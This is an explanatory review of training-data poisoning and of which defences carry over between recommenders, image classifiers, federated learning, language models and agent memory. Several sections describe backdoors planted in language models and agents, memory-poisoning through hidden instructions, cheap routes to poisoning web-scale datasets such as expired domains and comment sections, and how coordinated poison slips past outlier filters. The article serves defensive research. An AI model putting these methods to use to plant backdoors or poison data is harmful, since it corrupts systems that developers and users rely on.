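# Which defences against training-data poisoning transfer between machine learning systems

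## What poisoning is and what it means for a defence to transfer

Training-data poisoning means deliberately planting harmful records in the data a machine learning system learns from. A record is one unit of training data, such as a rating, a labelled image or a document. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) give an example of that kind of attack in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. Without breaking into your spam filter, a company floods your inbox with junk that mentions a competitor by name. The filter learns to associate the name with junk and starts sending the competitor's genuine emails to the spam folder.

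Researchers have since proposed defences for most systems that learn from outsiders' data, but they have studied some systems much more than others. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) noted that the vast majority of the poisoning literature dealt with classifying images, and NIST said much the same about backdoor defences in 2025. Anyone protecting a recommender or a language model is therefore likely to be using a defence developed for another kind of system, and needs to know whether it will still work.

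### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a system perform worse for everybody. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a 2024 survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues, attributes many such attacks on recommenders to competitors of the platform. This aim is usually the easiest to notice because the operator's ordinary accuracy figures fall, although by then the system is already damaged.

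Other attackers want one chosen wrong output and prefer everything else to keep working. They might make a classifier label one particular photograph of a dog as a parrot. In a recommender, they usually push one product up the list or a rival's product down. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, describe sellers who pay crowd workers a small fee per false rating, and say that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay face this daily. These attacks barely change overall accuracy, so monitoring it does little to reveal them. NIST calls them "notoriously challenging to defend against".

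The last aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the classic demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) reasonably treats backdoors as a special case of attacks that aim for a chosen wrong output. They still deserve a separate name because the attacker has to act twice, once on the training data and once on the input when the system is in use, which gives the defender a second chance to catch the attack.

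Poisoned records can have correct labels. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) defines clean-label poison as records that look correctly labelled to a human inspector but whose content the attacker has slightly altered. Rechecking labels therefore does not defend against it. An attacker might have to use this method against a malware detector, because outsiders can upload files to a shared threat-intelligence service but antivirus software assigns the labels, so the attacker controls only the files.

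Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a close counterpart for text in *Phantom Transfer*. They trained language models on question-and-answer records that read as ordinary short replies, which gave the models a hidden bias towards a chosen country or person. The bias persisted despite the 11 data-level defences they tried, including a filter model given an exact description of the attack. In the main experiments every training record was poisoned, a far larger share than most defences are designed for, so the result is better evidence that poisoned data can look harmless than that a small amount of it is enough.

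### How each system learns, and who can write to its data

A contributor is a person, account, website or device that supplies training data. What contributors can do varies a good deal between systems.

A recommender starts from a matrix of ratings with one row per user and one column per item. Most cells are blank. In MovieLens-100k, a standard set of film ratings with 943 users and 1,682 films, the average user has rated 106 films. The system estimates the missing ratings from similarities between users or between items, then shows each user a top-N list, which contains the N unrated items with the highest predicted scores. Anyone can register and rate, so an attacker can add whole rows to the matrix by opening fake accounts (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *PORE*). When one attacker runs several such accounts, security researchers call each one a Sybil, and the recommender literature often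 calls it a shill.

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into a fixed set of classes. Developers often get these examples from the web or outside vendors because collecting and labelling their own is expensive. Many teams also take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of their own. A contributor is anyone who can get an example into the original training set or the fine-tuning set.

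In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without handing over their data. Each device trains on its own data and sends back a model update, a long list of numbers describing how the model should change. A server combines the updates and sends out the new model. A hostile device can tamper with its own data, or it can send made-up numbers directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. The server never sees the training records, so it cannot use a defence that inspects them. These categories overlap. For example, Wang and colleagues cover recommenders that learn by federated training.

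A language model is trained in several stages, and different people can contribute data to each. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection drawn largely from the web, so anyone with a website may be a contributor, including someone who buys a domain that a published dataset still links to. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example answers. After that, they often collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and train the language model to score well with it. Both of the later stages may draw on large numbers of people whom the developer may know only slightly.

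Two other stores matter for language models, though neither is training data. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that software searches when a question comes in, adding the best matches to the model's input. Agent memory is a store that an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) writes and consults in later sessions. The model reads both at run time, which does not change its weights. If an operator deletes a bad entry, later inputs no longer contain it, unless the agent has already copied it elsewhere. Deleting a bad training record, by contrast, has no effect on the trained model until somebody retrains it.

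Researchers also call attacks on these stores poisoning, and they are similar enough to training-data poisoning that the defences are worth comparing. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe an agent's memory as a store with one function that writes to it and another that retrieves from it. In their account, the attacker has no direct access to the store. The agent writes to it, using web pages, emails and documents it encounters while working. It may do so because it is following an instruction in one of those texts, because it has standing instructions to save useful facts, or because it is summarising a long session or turning a finished task into a reusable procedure.

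One successful write to an agent's memory can persist across sessions. In a trace from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, text that reached an agent's memory in session 1 was still going into its input before session 20. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were marketing themselves this way, hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a reader's assistant would remember the company as a trusted source. It counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

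### Three senses of transfer

People who say that a defence "transfers" may mean that the same procedure works unchanged in the new system, that the principle works once someone has redesigned the procedure, or that a mathematical guarantee carries over. A defence can transfer in one of these senses without transferring in the others.

NIST describes one procedure without a guarantee, a detector by Xu and colleagues that trains a second classifier to judge whether a given model contains a backdoor. The method is general enough to apply to models of images, speech, tables and text, but there is no proof that it will catch the next attack. It also requires training thousands of practice models, which takes a lot of computation.

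A defence may also run on a new system but fail to protect it. Spectral signatures, a method that looks for records that stand out in a model's internal representation of the data, did well on image classifiers. According to NIST, Severi and colleagues found it ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

The idea behind a defence can transfer even when its procedure does not. In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested seven existing backdoor detectors, all built for classifiers trained from scratch on labelled data, in other kinds of training. When the poison was in unlabelled data, one detector could not run, and the others, after some adaptation, each caught fewer than 26% of the poisoned records on average. Pan and colleagues kept the idea that a model behaves differently on poisoned records than on clean ones, and built a new method that deliberately widens that difference.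 Its average detection rate on unlabelled data was 69.3% higher than that of the best existing method. However, *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that existing defences still fail to generalise across types of trigger, especially on large datasets.

A guarantee can remain valid when it is transferred to another kind of system but become too weak to be useful. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output. Researchers had already derived one for classifiers that take a vote among many models, and Jia and colleagues adapted it to recommenders as directly as they could. The theorem still held, but on MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, the recommendation quality it could certify fell to zero as soon as the attacker had one fake account.

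The voting method transferred, but a useful guarantee required a new proof. An image has one right label, while a user has many right films, and the old proof could only treat each film separately. Jia and colleagues wrote a proof that treats the films jointly and guarantees that at least r of the N recommended items stay on the list whatever the fake accounts do. This guarantee addresses only general damage. It leaves N − r places unprotected, and a seller promoting a product needs just one of them. Jia and colleagues leave defence against such promotion to future work.

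Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. NIST notes that protection against poisoning follows directly from this definition, so the guarantee transfers to any model trained this way. But such models may be less accurate than ordinary ones, and the loss of accuracy could make a system not worth using even though the guarantee still holds.

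### Five questions to ask of any defence

Most of these failures come from an assumption that held in the old system but not in the new one. We can identify such assumptions by asking five questions.

1. What is one unit of contribution? It could be a rating, an account's whole row of ratings, a model update, a document or an entire website. In MovieLens-100k, a single fake account that rated every film would add 1,682 ratings, equal to 1.7% of all the genuine ones. A defence that tolerates one bad account is therefore promising far more than a defence that tolerates one bad rating.

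2. What bounds the attacker? Every defence assumes an attacker's budget, the most poisoned records or fake accounts it is meant to withstand, and something in the world has to keep the attacker within it. Jia and colleagues point to the resources it takes to register and maintain accounts. Pan and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons no more than half of the training set. Where accounts or web pages cost almost nothing, it is fair to ask what enforces such a limit.

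3. What signal separates good data from bad? Fake raters may have odd rating patterns, and poisoned images may stand out inside the model. An attacker who knows which signal the defender uses can try to remove it, and fake accounts have done this successfully in experiments on recommenders. Some defences, voting among them, do not need a signal at all.

4. What does the defender trust beforehand? *Wild Patterns Reloaded* sorts defences partly by whether the defender has a separate clean dataset and controls the training. Pan and colleagues need a small trusted reference set, a body of data assumed clean, although it can do without labels. The requirement is easy to overlook. The algorithm with which Jia and colleagues calculate their guarantee takes a clean rating matrix as its input, and a platform that already has fake accounts does not possess one.

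5. What form does the output take? Votes for a single label are easy to count. Votes for a list take more care, as the recommender case showed. For free text it is not obvious what a majority would even be, since two models can give the same answer in entirely different words.

### A running example

Suppose that a system has 1,000 contributors. Of these, 980 are honest and independent of one another, and the other 20 are fake accounts run by one attacker. The operator sees 1,000 accounts and does not know which are fake, or how many. The attacker holds 2% of the accounts, though not necessarily 2% of the records. The same numbers look like this in different systems:

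| System | The 1,000 contributors | What the 20 fake accounts supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Registered users | 20 rows of ratings | A top-N list for each user |
| Classifier | People who upload labelled images | Images, with or without false labels | One label per image |
| Federated learning | Devices | 20 model updates in each round in which all take part | A shared model |
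| Language model, pretraining | Websites | The pages of 20 sites | Free text |
| Language model, preference data | People who compare answers | Their comparisons | Free text |
| Agent memory, read at run time | Outside sources that the agent consults | Text that the agent may save | Answers and actions |

The 1,000 accounts belong to 981 people, one of whom is the attacker, with 20 accounts. The attacker therefore gets 20 votes if the system counts one vote per account. Counting one vote per person reduces that to one, but only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

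## How many poisoned records or fake accounts a defence assumes

A guarantee against poisoning holds only up to the number of poisoned records or fake accounts it assumes. A proof that a recommendation list withstands 20 fake accounts does not cover 21. Anyone moving a defence to a new system also needs to know whether the limit is a fixed count or a share of the total, because a fixed share allows more poisoned records or accounts as the system grows, while a fixed count does not.

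In the running example, a limit of 20 accounts is the same as a limit of 2%. If the honest contributors double to 1,960 and the attacker still has 20 accounts, those accounts make up only about 1% of the total. The attacker would then have to open another 20 accounts to reach the limit of a defence that tolerates 2%, but would already be at the limit of one that tolerates 20 accounts.

The growth has cut the attacker's strength by about half if the harm depends on their share of accounts. But if 20 accounts can do the damage in a crowd of any size, the growth has not made anyone safer, and an operator who watches the percentage fall will be falsely reassured.

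### Backdoors in language models mostly follow a count

Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe because developers train them on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned data. A model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, and an attacker would have to insert 260 million poisoned tokens to reach 0.1%.

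Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while model and dataset size grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They used a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

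They found the same pattern in two other settings. When they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned records the model had seen. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

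Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. More importantly, Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They therefore showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a raw model, but did not show that a finished chatbot would still contain it.

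Later experiments support the idea that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned records, but they give less support to 250 as that number. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of around 50 records for one fine-tuning backdoor, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 records and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an agent misuse its software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned records, even when those were 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Dataset size hardly mattered within each experiment, but the two thresholds differ about twentyfold.

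Harder behaviours may need far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data and tested whether the resulting agents would run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, no agent ran the command, whether it had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. When 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts with another.

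Their intermediate results do not fit any simple rule. For the second kind of trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three model sizes, with the corpus scaled to match each model. The rates would not vary this way if success depended only on the number of poisoned documents or only on their share of the corpus. Each rate comes from a single training run, though, so the variation may be mostly noise.

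Defenders should therefore not assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are harmless. Nor can they rely on a growing corpus to dilute the poison enough to prevent a backdoor. Filtering is also difficult, because if 250 documents are enough and the attacker plants 2,500, a filter that catches 90% of them still lets enough through.

### When clean data helps and when it makes things worse

Adding clean data can even strengthen the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned records meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. On their own, the records had no effect. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean records of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

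The proposed explanation is that when a model is trained only on poison, the trigger appears in every record, so the model cannot learn that the trigger matters. Clean records without the trigger provide the contrast. The effect is not limited to language models. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, 9,000 clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned records, and in language models unrelated clean data weakened the effect. But an auditor who checks a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could find it harmless and let it through.

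Clean data does dilute poison that causes general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of their training data rose. The damage Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halving the share therefore divides the damage by about 2^a.

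Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a would normally be exactly 2 if the trained model responded smoothly to small amounts of poison. The values they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so an operator cannot assume that an exponent measured on a small model will hold for a large one.

A fair first guess is that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned records or fake accounts, and other attacks on their share of the total, but the evidence is thin. The hidden biases that Draganov and colleagues planted, which needed no trigger, depended on the share rather than the number.

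### How much of the web an attacker can control

Whether 250 documents is a small number or a large one depends on how easily an attacker can get them into the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of one way to do this. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images again. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses.

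At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each of ten such datasets for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is about 40,000. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

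Carlini and colleagues then tested whether so little control was enough by training an image model on LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, all from domains that together would have cost $1,000. The replaced images were 0.00025% of the data, and they made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers also estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles just before the site takes the snapshots that developers download. They did not account for bans and limits on editing, which would lower the figure. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain attack and found none.

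The remedy for expired domains is to list a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, for each original image in the dataset. Downloaders can then discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted their maintainers, but three released later did not. The check can also shrink a dataset considerably. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, presumably mostly because site owners had resized or re-encoded the others.

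A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone collected it, but does not help if the file was already poisoned by then. Carlini and colleagues could not find a better test for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who reviews it. Pages also change legitimately, by any amount, so a large change is not suspicious in itself. The researchers conclude that any notion of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best". They tentatively suggest accepting a caption only if many different sites pair it with the same image, which would force an attacker to control many sites.

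Researchers have since found that attackers can use public comment sections, which requires no domains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found such sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. Working on saved copies to avoid harming real sites, they estimated that 72% of planted comments would survive text extraction, and that 5.5% of those would survive a typical set of quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To place 250 documents there, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is within reach of automated tools.

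Poisoned text that gets into the training data may have little effect. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias, while one ten times larger kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models retained their backdoor better. The two groups planted different behaviours, and neither tested models close to the size of the leading commercial ones, so it is still unclear whether scale helps the attacker.

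### Why it matters to keep records grouped by source

Developers usually combine data from all their sources before training. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this discards information a defence needs about which source each record came from.

In their setting, N sources supply m records each, and an attacker who knows the data and the learning algorithm rewrites everything from a fraction α of the sources. If the learner merges the records, then whatever method it applies, there are problems on which the attacker has a more than 1 in 20 chance of pushing the error above α/(8(1 − α)). These include problems that a perfect classifier could solve. In the running example α is 0.02, so this floor is about 0.26%, and no amount of extra data removes it. Kearns and Li (1993) had earlier proved a floor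 of α/(1 − α), or about 2%, for an attacker who can alter each record of a single dataset with probability α.

If the learner keeps the sources apart, the floor disappears. The method works as follows:

1. For each pair of sources, find the candidate model whose error differs most between the two. That difference is the distance between the sources.
2. Keep a source only if it is close to at least half of the others.
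3. Merge the records from the sources that remain and train on them as usual.

Because fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, any source that passes the second step must be close to at least one honest source. A malicious source can pass only by supplying data so similar to honest data that it does little harm.

With k honest sources, the error above the best achievable then shrinks roughly in line with 1/√(km) + α/√m. The first term is what the honest data would give on their own and the second is the price of having an attacker. For 980 honest contributors with 100 records each, the two terms come to about 0.003 and 0.002. A contributor who learned alone from 100 records would face a term of 0.1, so honest contributors gain by pooling their efforts even with 20 fake accounts in the room. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms and are good only for comparison.)

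The result transfers only to systems where more than half of the sources are honest and the honest sources all draw their records from the same distribution. Shoppers with different tastes and phones with different owners fit the second condition poorly. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a proof by Qiao (2018) that when honest sources differ in the inputs they see, a learner can still find a good model for each source but not one shared model for all. The method also ignores how much computation it needs. Comparing two sources requires searching every possible setting of the model, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

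Each source must also supply many records. In this theory, if the fraction of corrupt sources, α, stays fixed at, say, 2%, the attacker can keep the error above about α/(8m), where m is the number of records per source, however many sources join. With one record per source, there is nothing to compare within a source, so grouping records by source doesn't help. If the number of corrupt sources stays fixed instead, say at 20 fake accounts, α shrinks as honest sources join, and learning becomes about as fast as it would be with no attacker.

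The theorem doesn't contradict the experiments with 250 documents, because the two concern different harms. The theorem is about average error, and a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase hardly changes the average. This kind of guarantee could therefore hold in full while a backdoor remains in place.

It is still worth keeping records grouped by contributor, because any defence that counts contributors depends on that grouping. Recommenders already have it because each user is a row of the matrix, and federated servers have it because they receive one update per device. A web crawl has it only if the developer stores each page's address with its text. A folder of labelled images from an outside vendor may have lost it permanently, which would leave a defence from federated learning with no contributors to count.

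### What an extra identity costs

Grouping by source helps only if the attacker cannot create many more sources. In the running example, the attacker needs 980 accounts to match the honest contributors, which is 960 more than they have. The safety of assuming an honest majority therefore depends on how much 960 accounts cost. If accounts are free, the assumption is unjustified, and no defence that treats all accounts alike can withstand an unlimited supply of them.

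Fake accounts at a shop can cost very little. If registration takes only an email address, the number an attacker can create depends mostly on how much time they spend. The shop can ask for a phone number, or accept ratings only from people who have bought the product. The second rule is weaker than it sounds, because a seller who buys their own product gets most of the money back. Identity checks also don't stop the paid crowd workers described in the previous section, who are real people with real accounts.

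A phone costs more than an email address, but an attacker in federated learning may not need one, because the server receives only messages. If the server cannot distinguish a phone from a program imitating one, adding a device costs no more than running another copy of the program. If phones contain a chip that can prove to the server that they are genuine, the attacker has to buy or hijack actual phones, and a budget of 20 devices becomes a real limit. The same defence could therefore be sound in one federated system and worthless in another that runs identical training code.

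Web domains at least have a market price, but one cheap domain may hold thousands of a dataset's images. A limit on domains can therefore permit many poisoned records unless the developer also caps how many records each domain supplies. An expired domain also keeps the reputation its former owner built up, so its age is poor evidence that its current owner is honest.

Comment sections and Wikipedia cause a different problem, because they let an attacker write on somebody else's domain. A defence that groups web pages by domain would attribute the text to the site's owner, so an attacker who had planted comments on 100,000 pages would be counted as controlling no domains.

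## Removing records that look abnormal

An operator who cannot keep poisoned records out can still try to find and delete them before training. These defences assume that poisoned records differ from honest ones in a way the operator can measure. That is plausible, because a poisoned record just like the honest ones would hardly change what the model learns. But the operator has to know what to measure, and a measurement that reveals fake film ratings may be useless for images or text.

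### Fake profiles in recommenders

In the 2000s, the fake accounts in recommender experiments followed fixed rules. Some gave random ratings, for example, while others stayed close to each film's average. Researchers calculated features of each account's row of ratings, such as how far it strayed from the averages and how closely it matched other rows, and trained a classifier on them to separate real rows from fake ones. Williams (2006) is a technical report on such features. Detection improved when researchers modelled some of the features on particular attacks, but this also tied the detector to known attacks.

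Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, objected that existing detectors needed a lot of training data and had low precision, so many of the accounts they flagged belonged to real users. Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, used a statistical method that needs no labelled examples. The operator measures how each user's ratings vary together with everyone else's, finds the few directions that account for most of this shared variation, called principal components, and calculates how much each user contributes to them. Real users contribute because their tastes overlap. An account full of random or average ratings has less in common with other users and contributes little, so the operator removes the accounts with the smallest contributions.

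This ranks the accounts but doesn't show how many are fake, so the operator has to supply that number. Suppose the ranking in the running example puts all 20 fake accounts at the top. An operator who guesses 10 leaves half of the fake accounts in place, and one who guesses 50 deletes 30 real users. Those 30 would probably be people with unusual tastes, since their ratings also have little in common with anyone else's.

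According to Wang and colleagues, the fixed recipes became easy to detect once defenders understood them, and researchers moved on to more sophisticated attacks. A detector's success against the old recipes is therefore weak evidence that it would catch current attacks, even on recommenders.

### The main direction of variation in a classifier

Photographs vary so much in their raw pixels that a small planted mark does not make an image an outlier. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tried outlier detection directly on images and found the signal too weak. They had more success with a neural network's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network calculates for each image shortly before it chooses a label. If a planted mark always comes with the label "bird", training tends to amplify the mark in that representation because it predicts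 the label so well. Their method, spectral signatures, has seven steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every record with one label, say "bird", and save the network's representation R(x) of each record x.
3. Calculate the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find v, the direction along which the resulting differences vary most.
5. Give each record the score ((R(x) − R̄)·v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
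6. Delete the highest-scoring records, 1.5 times as many as the most poisoned records the operator expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

This resembles Mehta and Nejdl's method, but they removed the accounts that contributed least to the main directions of variation, whereas Tran and colleagues remove the records that lie farthest along one. In a recommender, the tastes of real users create the main directions. Within a single class of similar images, the poison can create the main direction if there is enough of it. Anyone applying this technique to a new system has to work out whether the main directions come from the legitimate records or the poison.

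Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works when the average representations of the clean and poisoned records are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of one label's records, which must be below one half, and let σ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of each group's representations in any direction. The score separates the two groups almost completely if their averages are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. This distance is about 8σ when 10% of the records are poisoned and about 17σ when 2% are.

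The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method may work well below this limit. Still, the rarer the poison, the more it must differ from the clean data before the proof applies. Souly and colleagues poisoned their largest model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. At that share, the required distance would be about 1,900 standard deviations, so the proof gives little assurance to anyone filtering a web crawl.

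The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of them, and the retrained network misclassified marked images about as rarely as a network trained without poisoned images. The filter missed the most poisoned images, 57 of 250, in the run with the weakest backdoor, which had worked on 74% of marked images before filtering. The remaining images were too few to keep the backdoor working, and the retrained network misclassified only 2% of marked images.

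The filter deletes many clean records along with the poisoned ones. An operator who expects up to 250 poisoned images, and doesn't know which class the attacker chose, deletes 375 from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean. This hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, where many images resemble one another, but it could do more harm in a dataset where each record contains something that others lack.

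### Where spectral signatures stop working

The method depends on the attack leaving a strong trace in the representation, and not every backdoor does. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on a different kind of backdoor, whose poisoned images had representations close to those of genuine images in the same class. The filter searched 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and flagged 135. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images. For most of the class pairs tested, the filter caught none, even though it was given the class to search.

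Two related methods use the same internal representations. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and treats a suspiciously small group as poison. SPECTRE estimates how the clean records vary, then uses that estimate to rescale the representations, which should make poison stand out more. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods and spectral signatures against eight backdoors on CIFAR-10.

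In one test by Khaddaj and colleagues, 1.5% of the data were poisoned with false labels, and the undefended network correctly classified only 20% of images containing the trigger. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left that figure at about 20%, and spectral signatures raised it to 31%, compared with 87% for ordinary images. But against a clean-label attack with 5% poison, spectral signatures raised the figure from 42% to 86%, while the other two defences reached only 51%. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of spectral signatures and used a different network from Tran and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference from the original results. Even so, a defence's success against one attack doesn't guarantee success against another on the same dataset.

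Researchers have also adapted the procedure to models of computer code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that earlier researchers had detected two simple kinds of trigger in simple code models at high rates, but it was still unclear how well the method would detect stealthier triggers. To apply it, the researchers chose the output of a language model trained on code as the representation, and they tried several directions of variation where the original method uses one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same label-by-label procedure for code, in a setting where poisoning 1% of the data made the backdoor work every time.

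Training records for code classifiers can still be grouped by label, but a chatbot's training answers have no labels, so an operator would have to invent groups or look for one main direction in the whole dataset. In a large collection of text, that direction could easily reflect topic, language or length. The method can fail even with labels, as NIST reports it did on clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

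### Lowering a record's weight instead of deleting it

Deleting abnormal records requires the operator to choose a cut-off. An alternative is to keep every record but give the abnormal ones less influence. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) does this for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, from a weighted sum of features.

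They judged each record by the shape of its neighbourhood. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the distance from one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid block, it takes in eight times as many. The exponent, 2 for the sheet and 3 for the block, is the local dimension. Weerasinghe and colleagues estimate it for each record from the distances to its nearest neighbours, then calculate a ratio:

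N-LID = average local dimension of the record's neighbours ÷ local dimension of the record itself

A record that fits in with its neighbours has a ratio near 1. Poisoned records tended to have higher ratios, and one example had a ratio of 2.89. The researchers rescale the ratios so that the lowest in the dataset becomes v = 0 and the highest becomes v = 1, then give each record a weight of 1 − √(2v − v²). A record halfway along the scale gets a weight of 0.13, and the record at the top gets zero. Training multiplies each record's squared error by its weight, so suspicious records that fit badly have less influence on the model.

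Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried a gentler curve that gives the halfway record a weight of 0.75. The harsh curve did better on four of the five datasets. They attribute this to redundancy, since a linear model can lose many clean records before its predictions get worse. For the same reason, the defence made predictions only slightly worse when there was no attack.

With up to 20% of the data poisoned, the harsh weighting reduced the average squared error by about 67% on house prices and by 9% to 12% on loan interest rates, compared with an undefended model. It made almost no difference on simulated radio transmissions. TRIM, an earlier defence that repeatedly drops the records the model fits worst, did better than the harsh weighting in one of the two house-price tests and worse in the other. It increased the error on the radio data. On each of two datasets with few features, at least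 one older method did better than the new weighting.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also found a flaw in how TRIM's designers had tested it. The designers' code placed the poisoned records after the clean ones, and TRIM's first round trained on the first n rows, where n was the number of clean records. TRIM therefore started with exactly the clean data. Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running their own comparison.

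The weighting needs no estimate of the number of poisoned records, which is an advantage over TRIM and spectral signatures. But the attacks in these tests were not adaptive. And because the method scales the ratios within each dataset, at least one record always gets a weight of zero, even if none are poisoned. That matters little for a linear model of house prices, but in a recommender the record could belong to the only user who likes a particular kind of film.

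### Attacks that pass the outlier tests

Outlier tests work best on oddities that arise independently, such as typing errors or faulty sensors. An attacker can coordinate all of the poisoned records and choose them with the tests in mind. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied what happens then. They used linear classifiers with two classes and five filters, each of which removed the most abnormal records by one measure:

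- distance from the average of the record's class
- distance from that average along the line joining the two class averages
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the record
- how much of the record lies outside the data's main directions of variation
- distance to the record's fifth-nearest neighbour

Adding 3% poisoned data raised classifiers' error rates even when filters removed records that looked abnormal. The error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier that separates positive from negative IMDB film reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

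A test based on neighbours is easy to fool because poisoned records in a tight group count as each other's neighbours. Distance from the class average is harder to manipulate, since a few records hardly move the average. Koh and colleagues searched for the most harmful records that would still pass tests like this one. Such records need not be very abnormal individually, because many of them push the model in the same direction. They also need not fit the model badly, so an operator cannot rely on deleting whatever the trained model gets most wrong.

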